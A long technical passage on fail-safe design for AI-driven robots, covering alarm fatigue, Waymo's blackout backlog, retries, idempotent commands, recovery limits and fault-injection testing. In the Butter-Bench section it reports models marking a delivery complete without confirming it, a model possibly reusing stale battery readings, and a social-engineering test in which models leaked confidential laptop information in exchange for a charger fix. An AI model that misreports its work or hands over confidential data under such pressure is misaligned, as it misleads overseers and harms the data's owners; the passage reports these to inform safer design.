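Needless stops also change how people behave. When most alarms on a hospital ward require no action, staff respond more slowly, turn the volume down, or stop responding. Hospital staff call this "alarm fatigue". If the home's robots carry out 200 tasks a day, the detector in the example raises about 13 alarms a day, ten of them false. After answering several false alarms, a nurse may well finish other work before responding to the next one. The detector has then made the robot less safe, because its designers relied on her to respond.

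The second objection is more serious for a robot that works among busy people, because false alarms make them less responsive to true ones. The robot should still act on doubt near a hot drink or a person's hand, but elsewhere it should try less disruptive responses first. It can slow down, look from another angle, or put the cup back and try once more, and call someone only if that fails. Designers should also ask the staff how many calls a day they can answer, and treat that number as a limit. If the limit is only five, they need a better detector, a more capable robot, or fewer kinds of task.

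### When every car asks at once

Asking for help works only if someone is free to answer. The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025 tested this on a large scale, when a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses and traffic lights went dark across the city.

The cars that stopped belonged to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. They treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and occasionally send a remote worker a request to confirm that their choice is safe. According to a company statement quoted in eWEEK's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps*, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a spike in these requests. The resulting backlog delayed replies, which added to the congestion.

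The cars' requests for help made the gridlock worse, although Waymo may be right that the main causes were the scale of the outage and the number of dark traffic signals (*Autonomously navigating the real world*, 2025). The company suspended its service and told the cars to pull over and park. Smart Cities Dive reported that it then brought them back to their depots in waves.

Each request was probably reasonable by itself. A confirmation takes a remote worker a few seconds, which is little work on an ordinary day, when one car meets a broken traffic light. But the blackout led cars all over the city to request confirmation at around the same time. As with lost heartbeats, the average rate of requests is a poor guide to the peak rate.

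According to an article from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis, so someone had to free certain cars before others could move. That is difficult if remote workers deal with each car separately, in the order requests arrive.

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of requests for help that its cars send to remote workers. It announced a software update that gives the cars information about regional power cuts, so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. The company also promised to revise its emergency plans and train more first responders, eWEEK reported. Reducing requests is sensible if the cars handle dark junctions well without help. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that they do, but the figure comes from Waymo and doesn't show how many of those crossings involved a remote worker.

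### Who answers, and how fast

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies, including Waymo, about their remote workers. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), Waymo replied that about 70 were on duty worldwide at any given time, in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. These workers advise the cars but don't steer them. Only a US team that handles crashes and other safety incidents can move a stopped car.

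Waymo says the typical one-way delay between car and worker is about 150 ms for its American centres and 250 ms for those abroad. If the worker is in the Philippines, the network therefore adds about half a second to each exchange of question and answer. A car at 30 mph (48 km/h) travels almost 7 m in that time, which would make remote steering risky. Half a second hardly matters for a car waiting at a junction, because the worker needs longer than that to look at the picture. In the blackout, the wait for a free worker was the delay that mattered.

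A commentary on the website Human Progress compares the 70 workers with a fleet of about 3,000 vehicles, or 43 vehicles per worker, and argues that the cars must handle nearly everything by themselves. This is a fair conclusion about ordinary days, but with so few workers, the system also relies on few cars needing help at the same time.

A quick answer from a person can also be wrong. Senator Markey's office reports that a federal investigation of a Waymo incident casts doubt on all the companies' claims that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. A person who sees a junction through a car's cameras has no better view than the car, and may have already handled dozens of requests that hour. The care-home robot should put a person's answer through the same gates as a chunk from the model.

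### How a queue for help fills up

Such a system can fail suddenly. Suppose, for illustration, that a fleet has 800 cars, each request takes a worker 30 seconds, and 40 workers are on duty. Each worker can answer 120 requests an hour, so together they can answer 4,800 an hour.

| Requests per car per hour | Total per hour | Workers needed | Result with 40 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 7 | Almost no waiting |
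| 6 | 4,800 | 40 | No spare capacity |
| 10 | 8,000 | 67 | Backlog grows by 3,200 an hour |

On an ordinary day, seven workers could keep up with the cars' requests for help, so 40 seems generous. If requests become ten times as frequent, the backlog reaches 320 within about six minutes, and a car that joins the queue at that point waits about four minutes.

In practice the backlog levels off, because a car waiting for an answer sends no new requests. It stops growing when the cars still driving send requests as fast as the workers can answer them. At ten requests an hour per car, that happens when 480 cars are driving. The other 320, or 40% of the fleet, are stopped at any given moment, perhaps many of them at junctions. If they block other cars and cause more requests, the number of stopped cars rises further.

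Sharing answers between cars is cheaper than hiring enough people for the worst hour, most of whom would be idle the rest of the year. Once a worker has confirmed that the lights at a junction are dark, every car that approaches it can use that answer for the next few minutes. The queue should also put the most dangerous stops first, so that a car in the middle of a junction gets an answer before one at the kerb. Every request needs a time limit, after which the car does something safe without help, such as turning off before the junction and parking if it still has room to move.

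The care home has the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose the corridor lights fail at night and all ten robots' camera images are too dark. If each robot calls the one nurse on duty, and each call takes three minutes, the last robot waits about half an hour. One message that the lights are out would be enough. Each robot should already have put down its cup and parked where it can wait without help. By the time the nurse answers, the surroundings may have changed, so each robot has to check them again before it resumes.

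## Recovering and restarting after a stop

Suppose the care-home robot loses its network link while carrying tea along a corridor. It pulls over to the wall and sets its brakes. Ninety seconds later the Wi-Fi comes back, heartbeats arrive on time, and every part of the robot works. Driving off immediately would usually be safe, but it would occasionally hurt someone.

### Why a restored link shouldn't start the motors

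A working link shows only that messages get through, not what has changed around the robot while it was stopped. During a ninety-second stop, a nurse may take the tea the robot was carrying, push the robot aside to get a bed past, or kneel in front of it to pick up a pen. People come closer to a machine that has stood still for a minute than to a moving one, because it looks switched off.

Links also tend to come back unsteadily. If reception drops in and out every few seconds, a robot that moves whenever it has a signal will keep starting and braking. A recovering network may also deliver commands that it delayed during the outage.

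When the fault ends, the alarm should therefore clear, but the robot should still need permission to move. Safety rules for machinery also make this distinction. Who gives permission depends on the stop. If the robot stopped briefly in a clear corridor and touched nobody, it can restart after its own checks, so that staff don't have to release it after every burst of lost heartbeats. After an emergency stop, a brake fault or contact with a person, someone who can see the robot should decide. A restart button on the robot's body is better for this than one in an app, because the person has to go to the robot to press it.

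### From standing still to moving

The order of work matters, because each step relies on the ones before it:

1. Hold the safe state. The brakes stay on and the arm stays folded until the last step.
2. Find out what changed. The robot checks what failed, for how long, and whether anyone moved its wheels or arm. It also waits for ten seconds of steady heartbeats (illustrative).
3. Discard queued commands.
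4. Observe again, with new pictures and new sensor readings.
5. Reconcile the record with the world.
6. Choose to resume the task, undo part of it, or hand it over to a person.
7. Restart at reduced speed.

Emptying the action buffer isn't enough for step 3, because a chunk that the server sent before the stop may still arrive. The robot can switch to a new session number at every stop and reject any command with an old number, much as it rejects old plan versions. The scheduling agent's task list also needs to be cleared or checked.

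Step 5 is easier if the robot logs each action before starting it and adds the result afterwards. If the log contains "start: put cup on table" but no result, the robot has to look to see whether the cup is on the table.

| What the sensors show | What probably happened | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Cup on the table, gripper empty | The robot finished, but lost the record | Mark the step as done |
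| Cup still in the gripper | The stop came before the release | Put the cup on the tray, then plan again |
| No cup in either place | Someone took it, or it fell | Hand over to staff |

Sensors are a better guide than the log to where things are, but the log holds facts that a camera can't supply, such as whose tea it is, whether it contains thickener, and how long it has been standing. The robot shouldn't serve a cup that it can't match to a log entry.

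Moving at reduced speed lets the robot test its new picture of the room with less risk. With the 300 ms watchdog and the braking figures used earlier, it needs 1.09 m to stop after losing the link at 1.5 m/s, and 0.24 m at 0.5 m/s. A collision at the lower speed also involves a ninth of the energy. The robot might return to full speed after ten chunks in a row pass all its checks.

### Which failed calls deserve a retry

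Some failures go away by themselves, and a retry makes sense only for those.

| Failure | Retry? |
|---|---|
| The connection drops or the service is busy | Yes, after a wait |
| The service reports too many requests | Yes, but no sooner than it allows |
| No answer arrives in time | Only if repeating the request is harmless, because the first one may have worked |
| The request is malformed or lacks permission | No, the same request will fail again |
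| A success code comes with outdated data | No, check another source |

The waits between retries should grow to give the service time to recover. In exponential backoff, the program waits a random time up to a limit, which doubles after each failure until it reaches a cap. With a first limit of 1 s and a cap of 30 s, the limits are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and then 30 s. The first five waits add up to 15.5 s on average.

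Backoff is far too slow for a moving robot, which has time for only one quick retry. It suits a robot that has already parked or an agent whose task can wait.

Retries also need a limit, and only one layer of the software should make them. If an agent, the library it uses and a gateway each try every request three times, one lookup can send 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests to a database that is already overloaded.

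A circuit breaker stops calls to a failing service altogether. It works like this (illustrative figures):

1. While the breaker is closed, calls go through and it counts failures.
2. After five failures in a row it opens, and every further call fails at once without leaving the machine.
3. After 30 s it lets one test call through. If that succeeds, the breaker closes. If not, it stays open for another 30 s.

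Suppose an agent looks up drink restrictions for 20 residents, and each of three attempts per resident takes 2 s to time out. Even without waits between attempts, the lookups would take two minutes to fail. With the breaker, they fail within 10 s, and a nurse can start on the list by hand. The software must report the restrictions it could not look up as "unknown", as with missing fields.

The breaker should not count malformed requests as failures. Otherwise one badly written query could block every good one. Each service also needs its own breaker, so that a failure in the billing system doesn't cut off the drinks database.

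### When every machine reconnects at once

Restored services often fail again because the machines waiting for them all try to reconnect at once. Suppose 1,000 robots in many care homes share a data centre that can set up 100 connections a second, in order of arrival. After an outage, all 1,000 request a connection at the same moment. Any robot that isn't connected within 2 seconds gives up and sends a new request.

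Suppose 1,000 robots try to connect at once to a server that handles 200 requests every 2 s, and each robot that is still waiting after 2 s abandons its request and sends a new one. In the first 2 s, 200 robots connect. The other 800 requests stay in the queue after the robots abandon them, and 800 new ones join behind. The server spends the next 2 s on 200 abandoned requests, and by then the new ones have expired too. The queue grows by 600 requests every 2 s, and no more robots connect, although the original fault is gone and the server is working at full capacity. Amazon's lease system got stuck in a similar way after the October 2025 outage.

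If each robot instead picks a random moment in the first 20 s to connect, about 50 requests arrive each second, half of what the server can handle. All 1,000 connect in roughly 20 s. Both the first attempt and the retries need random timing, because the first wave of requests caused the overload here. The server can help by discarding requests that have already expired.

The ten robots in one home should also start moving one at a time. If they all pulled away from the wall together, they would block the corridor they had just cleared.

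### Repeating a movement

Loading a web page twice is harmless, but repeating a robot's movement command can cause a collision. Suppose the server sends "move forward 10 cm" and the robot moves, but its acknowledgement gets lost. The server can't distinguish a lost command from a lost reply, so it sends the command again, and the robot moves 20 cm in total. If a resident's foot was 15 cm from where the robot started, the second movement hits it.

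"Go to x = 1.20 m" is an idempotent command, meaning that it has the same effect whether the robot carries it out once or several times. A robot already at 1.20 m stays there. The relative command "increase x by 0.10 m" is not idempotent, because carrying it out twice moves the robot 0.20 m.

| Risky to repeat | Idempotent version | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Move forward 10 cm | Go to x = 1.20 m | The robot's map shifted when it restarted |
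| Toggle the gripper | Open the gripper | The gripper has picked up a cup since |
| Pour 50 ml | Fill the cup to 150 ml | The resident has drunk some |

As the last column shows, an idempotent command is safe to repeat only if nothing else has changed in the meantime. A robot that refills a cup to the same line each time could give too much to drink to a resident whose doctor has limited their fluids, so idempotent commands still need an expiry time.

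Many VLA models also output relative movements, each a small change from the arm's current position. If the robot carries out the same chunk twice, the arm may move twice as far.

When a command has no idempotent form, a unique request number can prevent it from running twice. The sender creates one number for the action, saves it, and sends it with every attempt. The receiver stores the number with the result. If the number arrives again, the receiver returns the stored result without repeating the action.

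Every attempt at the same action must carry the same request number, which is easy to get wrong with a language model. An agent that gets no answer may write a new tool call in slightly different words, and the payment service will treat it as a second order. Ordinary code should therefore assign one number to each step of the plan. The receiver should also reject a request that reuses a known number with different contents.

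The number can show that a physical action began, but not how much of it was completed. If the robot stores the number and then loses power 5 cm into a 10 cm move, it needs a new observation to find out where it is.

### Actions that can't be undone

A robot can't return a poured drink to the pot, and an agent can't recall a sent payment, though the recipient can send the money back. An action that offsets an earlier one, such as a refund, is called a compensating action. Suppose an agent buys a kettle by reserving it, paying for it and booking a delivery. If no delivery is available, the agent works backwards, requesting a refund and then releasing the reservation.

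Compensation doesn't always fully undo an action. The refund for the kettle may take days, and the shop may keep a fee. The refund request can also fail or its acknowledgement can be lost, so it needs its own request number. Otherwise, a retry could refund the kettle twice. Some actions can't be compensated for at all. If the robot brings ordinary tea to the wrong resident, staff can pour it away, but they can't remove any that the resident has already swallowed.

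The irreversible step should come as late as possible. The agent should confirm the delivery slot before it pays, and the robot should check the resident, the drink and the cup before it pours. If the outcome of such a step is unknown, the machine should check whether it happened before repeating it, by requesting the payment's status or weighing the cup. If the check is inconclusive, the machine should hand over to a person instead of repeating the step, because a missing cup of tea is easier to correct than a second dose of medicine.

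### Backing up and trying again

VLA models rarely recover from their own mistakes. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) measured how often four models recovered without help after something went wrong during a task. π0.5 recovered in 31% of cases, Wall-X in 21%, ACT in 6% and SmolVLA in 3%. The counts are small, and ACT's 6% is only 2 recoveries in 31 chances.

One reason is that developers train these models mostly on successful demonstrations, so a dropped object puts the robot in a situation that its training barely covered. Landeg and Tambe (2026), in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, tried the simplest remedy, which is to reverse the arm and let the unchanged model have another go:

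1. A small network reads the VLA model's internal signals, much as SAFE does, and estimates the probability that the attempt will fail.
2. If the estimate passes a threshold, such as 99%, the software pauses the model.
3. The arm retraces its recent movements in reverse. The software uses the movements that the arm achieved, not the ones the model commanded, because an obstacle may have blocked some of them.
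4. The model takes over again. For the next 50 control steps or so, the software can't trigger another retreat, and it allows at most three per attempt.

The network needs recordings labelled only as successes or failures. The results below are from LIBERO-Long, a set of ten simulated multi-step tasks, with 2,500 attempts per setting.

| Model | Success without backtracking | With backtracking | Net cut in failures |
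|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 61.0% | 68.4% | 19% |
| π0.5 | 94.7% | 96.3% | 30% |
| π0-FAST | 85.3% | 92.4% | 48% |

The time allowed is the same in both columns. The figure for π0.5 is the least reliable, because its success rate rose by 0.7 percentage points instead of 1.6 in the runs that Landeg and Tambe hadn't used to choose the settings.

On shorter tasks the gains were small, and some results got slightly worse, because a needless retreat can spoil an attempt that was going well. If *F* is the share of attempts that would fail, *S* the share that would succeed, *c* the fraction of failures rescued and *b* the fraction of successes spoiled, the success rate changes by

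*cF* − *bS*.

As an illustration, suppose the care-home robot fails at 2% of its tasks, and backtracking rescues 30% of those but causes 1% of the others to fail. The success rate would change by 0.3 × 2 − 0.01 × 98, or about −0.4 percentage points, so the robot would do better without backtracking. If the robot failed at 20% of its tasks, the same method would add 5.2 points. Backtracking therefore suits weak models on hard tasks and becomes less useful as the model improves.

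Backtracking relies on a good failure detector. With π0.5 and a threshold of 99%, the detector caught 80% of failures and raised false alarms in 2% of successful runs. With a threshold of 90%, it caught 96% of failures and raised false alarms in 6% of successful runs. At the 90% threshold, one version of the retreat, which could last up to 150 steps, made π0.5 perform worse than it did with no recovery.

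The method also assumes that reversing the arm does no harm, and nobody has tested that on a real robot. Reversing doesn't restore objects the arm has displaced. If the arm reverses past the moment when it grasped a cup, the gripper opens, and because the arm returns only roughly to its old position, it might release the cup at the table's edge instead of where it picked it up. Someone may also have reached into the space behind the arm. When the care-home robot is carrying hot tea, its stored retreat is safer than reversing.

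### Working out what went wrong

Retrying from an earlier position doesn't help if an obstruction is still in the way, and *Recova* (2026) notes that plain retries often leave it there. Some systems therefore use a language model to work out what caused the failure.

*Conditional Multi-Stage Failure Recovery for Embodied Agents* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a failed step leads to up to three questions, and a fourth follows if the plan ends without success. Farag and colleagues tested it on TEACh, a set of simulated household tasks that the agent must infer from a conversation between two people. With all four stages, the agent completed 36.5% of tasks in familiar rooms, compared with 24.9% without recovery. In new rooms the rates were 31.2% and 22.1%.

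| Stage | What the software asks the model | Success without this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | Does the task need the failed step? | 33.7% |
| Preconditions | Does something else have to happen first? | 32.0% |
| Workaround | Is there another way to do it? | 35.4% |
| Review at the end | What is still missing? | 32.0% |

Looking for missing preconditions and reviewing the result helped most. Without either, success fell to 26.0%, almost as low as with no recovery. Workarounds added little, partly because the model's output included substitutes that TEACh doesn't accept, such as apples for lettuce in a salad. A person might accept that substitute, but a care-home robot shouldn't choose a substitute for thickened tea.

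The first stage, which skips failed steps that the model classifies as unimportant, should be used with caution. It helped because TEACh ends a task after 30 failed actions, so skipping pointless steps saved attempts. But when Farag and colleagues compared models, GPT-4o classified 66% of the failed steps as important and Qwen2.5 only 25%. A robot using this method might skip a step such as "check that the resident's hand is clear". Designers should mark such steps as compulsory so that no model can skip them.

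Detecting failures was very easy in this experiment because the simulator supplied exact information about the objects. A robot with real cameras would sometimes miss a failure or misread the scene. Most mistakes in TEACh can also be undone, and none can injure anyone because the objects are simulated.

*ReCoVLA* (2026) trains recoveries in advance, with a separate correction for each of the common failures collected in simulation, such as a toolbox lid left open or a vegetable in the wrong container. The main VLA model runs by default while a vision-language model monitors for failures. When the monitor recognises one of the trained types, the matching correction takes over. The paper tests these corrections on a Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm.

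If the type of failure is unfamiliar, the main model continues. That is reasonable in a test, where the attempt then counts as unrecovered, but it would be the wrong default near people. The care-home robot should stop when it detects a failure for which it has no tested response. ReCoVLA also assumes that the scene can still be repaired, which is true of an open lid but not of a spilled drink.

### The robot that couldn't dock

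*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models on practical jobs, shows what can happen when recovery has no limit. Language models controlled a small wheeled robot in an office. The robot had a camera, a lidar and a tray but no arm. The model chose one command at a time, and the commands included both kinds of movement described above, driving a given distance and going to given coordinates. Each model tried each of six tasks five times. The tasks included finding a parcel, delivering butter and waiting for someone to take it.

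| Operator | Average success, October 2025 |
|---|---|
| People using the same commands | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 37% |
| GPT-5 | 30% |
| Gemini ER 1.5 | 27% |
| Grok 4 | 23% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7% |

Newer models have since replaced the leading ones and would probably score higher. One weakness that matters directly for recovery is that the models waited for confirmation that someone had taken the butter in only 10% of runs, compared with 67% for people. Grok 4 announced a delivery and sent the robot back to its dock six seconds later, so its record showed a completed task whether or not anyone had the butter.

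The docking failure happened earlier, while the team was still setting up the tests. The robot's battery was running down, its charging dock had stopped working properly, and an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, was in control. After two failed attempts, the model produced a recommendation that a person check the dock and move the robot. That was good advice, but the software kept sending the same instruction to dock again. The model's replies grew into pages of mock error messages, jokes about robot therapy and a musical about docking.

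The loop matters more than the odd text that got the attention. Sharrock and colleagues couldn't reproduce the outburst with newer models, although Claude Sonnet 4 did use more capital letters and emojis after each failure. A calmer model in the same loop would still have ended up with a flat battery, because the software had no limit on attempts and no way to pass a request for help to a person.

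The battery readings are also suspicious. The second reply and replies numbered 21 to 25 all give 19%, 14.11 V and −0.91 A, so the model may have been copying old readings instead of taking new ones. At that voltage and current, the robot was using about 13 W. If 19% meant 5 Wh (an assumed figure), it had about 23 minutes left to do something more useful.

To illustrate why three attempts are often enough, suppose 80% of docking failures have a temporary cause, such as a bad angle, and each new attempt in those cases works 70% of the time. In the other 20%, the dock is broken and no attempt can work.

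| Failed retries so far | Chance that the dock is broken | Chance that the next attempt works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 56% |
| 1 | 45% | 38% |
| 2 | 74% | 19% |
| 3 | 90% | 7% |

Each failed recovery attempt is evidence that the cause is permanent. Attempts also use battery charge that the robot may need to move out of a doorway.

Attempts to recover can also create new dangers. In the office tests, a model tried to warn people about stairs by driving closer to photograph them, and the robot went over the edge. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar misjudgement by Claude Opus 4.6, which was steering a four-legged robot. In its reasoning, the model described a small bin as safely to one side when it was directly ahead. The robot got a leg caught and dragged the bin a couple of metres before the researchers stopped it.

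A stranded robot may also be easier to exploit. Sharrock and colleagues made models believe that the charger was broken, then offered to fix it in exchange for confidential information from a laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture of the screen, perhaps without recognising what it showed. GPT-5 refused to send a picture but described where the laptop was. These conversations are too few to show that the low battery caused the behaviour. Still, a robot should never have more permissions during recovery than it has in normal operation.

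### A limit that leaves room for a clever model

Fixed rules can leave a robot stopped when a capable model could help it continue. Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf* describes a humanoid robot that clears up a kitchen it has never seen before. The system, HomeBody, comes from Stanford and Caltech and uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If the hand misses an object, the robot tries a different grip or stands somewhere else. If that fails, it reports the problem to Astra, which makes a new plan. A rule that ended the task after the first missed grasp would have prevented both the retries and the new plan. So far the team has shown two tasks in one laboratory kitchen, which is promising but gives little evidence of how often the new plans work.

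Berman and colleagues let language models accept, change or replace a VLA model's movements. On 40 standard simulated tasks, the VLA model did better alone than with any of the language models tested. Claude Mythos Preview did worse than two older Claude models because it overrode good movements too often. But on three new tasks that the VLA model couldn't do, the strongest language models sometimes succeeded. A capable language model is therefore most useful when the normal method has clearly failed, but strict rules would prevent its use in those cases.

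The two positions can be reconciled, because a limit can still leave room for invention. *ForkCast* (2026) offers a middle way, in which software chooses at the end of each chunk whether to continue or make one of several predefined repairs, such as changing the camera's view or correcting the arm's position. In the care home, the model could likewise choose tester-approved movements in any order, while the robot checks each one as usual. HomeBody's robot also stands still while Astra works out what to do, which is a good time to run a model if the robot is stable at rest.

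The designers could then set limits like these (illustrative):

| Limit on self-directed recovery | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 3 | The cause is probably permanent after that |
| Time | 2 minutes | Someone may be waiting, and the scene changes |
| Battery | 10 Wh left | The robot still has to put down its cup and park |
| Distance | 2 m from the stop | Staff know where to find the robot |
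| Unexpected contact with a person | None | The robot's picture of the scene may be wrong |

Ordinary code outside the model has to count the attempts and save the count in storage that survives a restart. If the count were kept only in the program's memory, a robot that crashed after every second attempt could keep trying forever. Only a completed task or a person should reset the count. A nurse who has looked at the dock can grant three more attempts, which takes her a few seconds and gives the robot new information about its chances.

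When any limit runs out, the model loses control and the robot carries out a fixed sequence. It puts down whatever it is holding, moves out of the way if its own sensors show a clear path, applies its brakes and sounds a buzzer. If it is touching or has touched someone, it instead stays where it is, yields to a light push and calls for help. Neither response uses the network or the model, and no model output can postpone them.

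## Testing the fail-safe behaviour and judging whether it is enough

The care-home robot's stored retreat, age limit on pictures and cap on recovery attempts matter only when something breaks, so months of smooth service reveal little about whether they work. Testers therefore cause failures deliberately, a practice called fault injection. According to *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a survey of robot software testing, fault injection often accompanies long simulations and repeated real-world runs.

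### Causing a fault on purpose

A fault-injection test follows the same steps whatever the fault:

1. Define the fault precisely enough for someone else to repeat it. "Slow network" is too vague, but "every reply arrives 400 ms late for ten seconds" will do.
2. Write down the pass condition before the test, so that nobody adjusts it to fit the result.
3. Choose the moment when the fault would do the most harm.
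4. Inject the fault and confirm in the logs that it reached the part under test.
5. Record what the machine does until it holds its safe state, then remove the fault and record the restart.
6. Repeat with other tasks and conditions, and run the same tasks without the fault for comparison.

Testers should choose when to inject a fault, because the most dangerous moments are short. If the robot holds tea above a lap for 3 s of a ten-minute round, a randomly timed fault will hit that period in only one run out of 200. Testers should instead trigger the fault when the arm reaches that position. The worst time to cut the link is just after a valid heartbeat, because the watchdog's full 300 ms must then pass before it trips.

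In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot controlled by the VLA model π0.5 and froze the picture from its wrist camera at different points in a task. The robot never succeeded when the picture froze at the start, but it succeeded in 69% of attempts when the freeze came after the gripper had closed.

The length of the test matters too. For the first second after the wrist camera's image froze, the models' movements went in almost the same direction as with a working camera, so a test that ended then would have missed the problem. Between 2.5 and 4 s, the two directions were almost unrelated.

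Software can inject many faults. In *ROS Help Desk* (2025), sensor messages pass through an extra program that can corrupt, drop or delay them, and a settings file specifies the sensor and the fault's type, size and frequency. A separate script kills programs to imitate crashes. These tests are easy to repeat, but they cover only the software that receives the altered messages, so testers should also switch off the Wi-Fi access point, cover the lens and disconnect the battery.

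### Making sure the fault arrives

A machine can pass a test because the fault never reached it. Simulators, for example, pause while the model computes, so slow replies don't affect the result. *When Delay Meets Drift* (2026) works around this by keeping the simulated robot moving on its old chunk of actions, so every action is at least as old as the delay under test. The experiment also combines delays with a rotated camera and uses the same random numbers throughout, so runs differ only in delay and camera rotation.

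Joy (2026), in *Alpha*, reports a test in which a simulated arm had to move a block while the software supplied old observations, with delays set to as much as 1.5 s. The simulation had only 0.5 s of history when the planner requested the scene, so the actual delay was 0.5 s at every setting. All the runs succeeded, but none tested the arm with a 1.5 s delay.

Joy also found that when the simulation decided at every step whether the grip would slip, a slip was certain, whatever the chosen probability. Deciding once per lift fixed this. All five runs failed at the mildest setting for corrupting a language model's plans, which still looks odd because that setting should have affected about 46% of plans. If each run used one plan, all five would be affected by chance only about 2% of the time.

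A test that finds no harm needs the same scrutiny. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a benchmark of faulty robot set-ups, added noise to the robot's reported position and found that it did no harm, after first confirming that the noise reached the exact data the models read. The paper notes that the test still understates a real sensor fault, which would also mislead the motor controller.

### Nine tests for the care-home robot

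The tests below use dummies, with force sensors where contact is possible. All figures are illustrative.

| Fault | When and how to inject it | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped link | Just after a heartbeat, with hot tea above a dummy's lap | The retreat starts within 350 ms and the cup is on the tray within 10 s |
| Slow replies | Add 600 ms to each reply while the robot drives at 1.5 m/s | No command runs on a picture over 700 ms old, and the robot slows down, then parks |
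| Repeated message | Send "move forward 10 cm" twice with one request number | The robot moves 10 cm in total |
| Reordered messages | Deliver "stop" before the "go" that came first | The wheels stay still |
| Frozen camera | Repeat one frame with new timestamps as the arm reaches for a cup | The arm stops within 1 s and waits for live pictures |
| Truncated output | Cut a chunk off after 31 of its 50 commands | None of the 31 reaches the motors, and the robot retries at most once |
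| Wrong unit | Send an elbow angle of 2 degrees as if it were 2 radians | The robot rejects the chunk without clipping it |
| Service error | Return an empty list of drink restrictions with a success code | The agent records "unknown" and the robot delivers nothing |
| Confident wrong answer | Send a well-formed chunk that pushes the gripper into a dummy hand | The arm stops before contact, or yields at low force and stays still until staff arrive |

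Testers should write the wrong chunk in the last row by hand, because waiting for the model to produce one could take months. The frozen-camera test needs new timestamps on the frozen images, because an age check alone would catch old ones. Yu and colleagues used a similar test for their monitor.

The table gives one activity for each fault. The robot has four activities, which makes 36 combinations of fault and activity, and each pass condition has to suit the safe state that the designers chose for that activity. Pairs of faults are also worth testing if they are likely to occur together, such as a dropped link and a low battery after a power cut.

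### What to measure

| Measure | Definition | Illustrative limit |
|---|---|---|
| Time to safe state | From the start of the fault until the machine reaches and holds its safe state | 1.1 s in a corridor, 10 s with a hot cup |
| Distance moved after the fault | How far the wheels and gripper travel in that time | 1.09 m in a corridor |
| Unprotected failures | Runs that end neither in a safely completed task nor in the safe state within the time limit | None in 300 |
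| Needless stops per hour | Stops when the machine would have succeeded unaided | 0.1 |
| Time to resume | From the end of the fault until the machine safely resumes its task | 30 s |
| Share resolved without a person | Faults after which the machine safely resumes by itself | 90% of those where its rules allow it |

The measures should be considered together because a designer can improve one at the expense of another. For example, a designer could eliminate unprotected failures by keeping the robot in its dock, or needless stops by making it ignore its monitors.

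Testers should report the slowest stop as well as the average, because an average can hide dangerous runs. If 19 stops take 0.4 s each and one takes 9 s, the average is 0.83 s, which looks acceptable. Needless stops are harder to count because nobody knows what a stopped robot would have done. In simulation, testers can repeat the run with the stop disabled, but on a real robot somebody has to judge from the recordings whether the stop was needed.

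The robot's own log is also not enough to measure the response. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a test plan that puts electrical signals and high-speed video on a shared clock, so engineers can divide the response time into detecting the problem, sending the signal and coming to rest. The plan includes lost communication, repeated restarts and nuisance triggers, and it labels each number as specified, configured or measured. The care-home robot's 300 ms timeout, for example, is a configured number, and only a recording of the robot stopping can show whether the timeout works.

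### Why task success misleads

Robot models are usually scored on task success, but this measure can miss harm. In simulations by Suh and colleagues, a wrist camera feed that was black or frozen from the start of the task caused most attempts to fail, but the two faults had very different physical effects.

| Model and wrist-camera fault | Tasks completed | Attempts with sustained high force | Attempts with a joint over its speed limit |
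|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, black | 21.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| π0.5, frozen | 0.0% | 36.0% | 38.0% |
| GR00T, black | 8.0% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| GR00T, frozen | 0.0% | 28.0% | 82.0% |

"High force" here means more than 100 N for at least five steps in a row. GR00T's task success is almost equally poor under both faults, but a frozen picture is far more dangerous for anyone within reach.

A robot can complete its task and still cause harm. π0.5 completed nine of ten attempts on a real arm with its main camera blacked out, but in two of those nine the robot touched something it shouldn't have. Two remedies the researchers tested raised success in some conditions but increased unintended contact or disturbance in others.

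A failed task can also be the right result. When Joy corrupted a language model's plans, the software rejected every plan and the arm stayed still, so all 15 runs counted as failures. A scripted planner succeeded in all 15 of its runs, but only because its plans bypassed the step where the corruption occurred. These runs explain the whole gap between the overall success rates, which were 44% for the language model and 64% for the script. In each of the other 60 pairs of runs, the planners either both succeeded or both failed, so the language model was no more to blame than the script for failures such as a slipping grip.

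That comparison with a simple planner is a good idea for any test. The experiment was small, with one simulated task, an old model and five runs per setting. Collisions counted as violent only above 3,000 N, roughly the weight of 300 kg, so the low number of safety incidents is weak evidence that a robot would be safe near people.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the robot passes all *n* independent trials. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound, the highest failure rate that is still reasonably plausible given these results. For large *n*, it is about 3/*n*.

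| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The 20 to 30 trials per scenario in the humanoid test plan are therefore enough to measure typical stopping times, but they could easily miss a failure that occurs once in 20 stops. One failure in 300 trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%. Testers then need about 470 trials in total, with no second failure, to bring the bound back to 1%.

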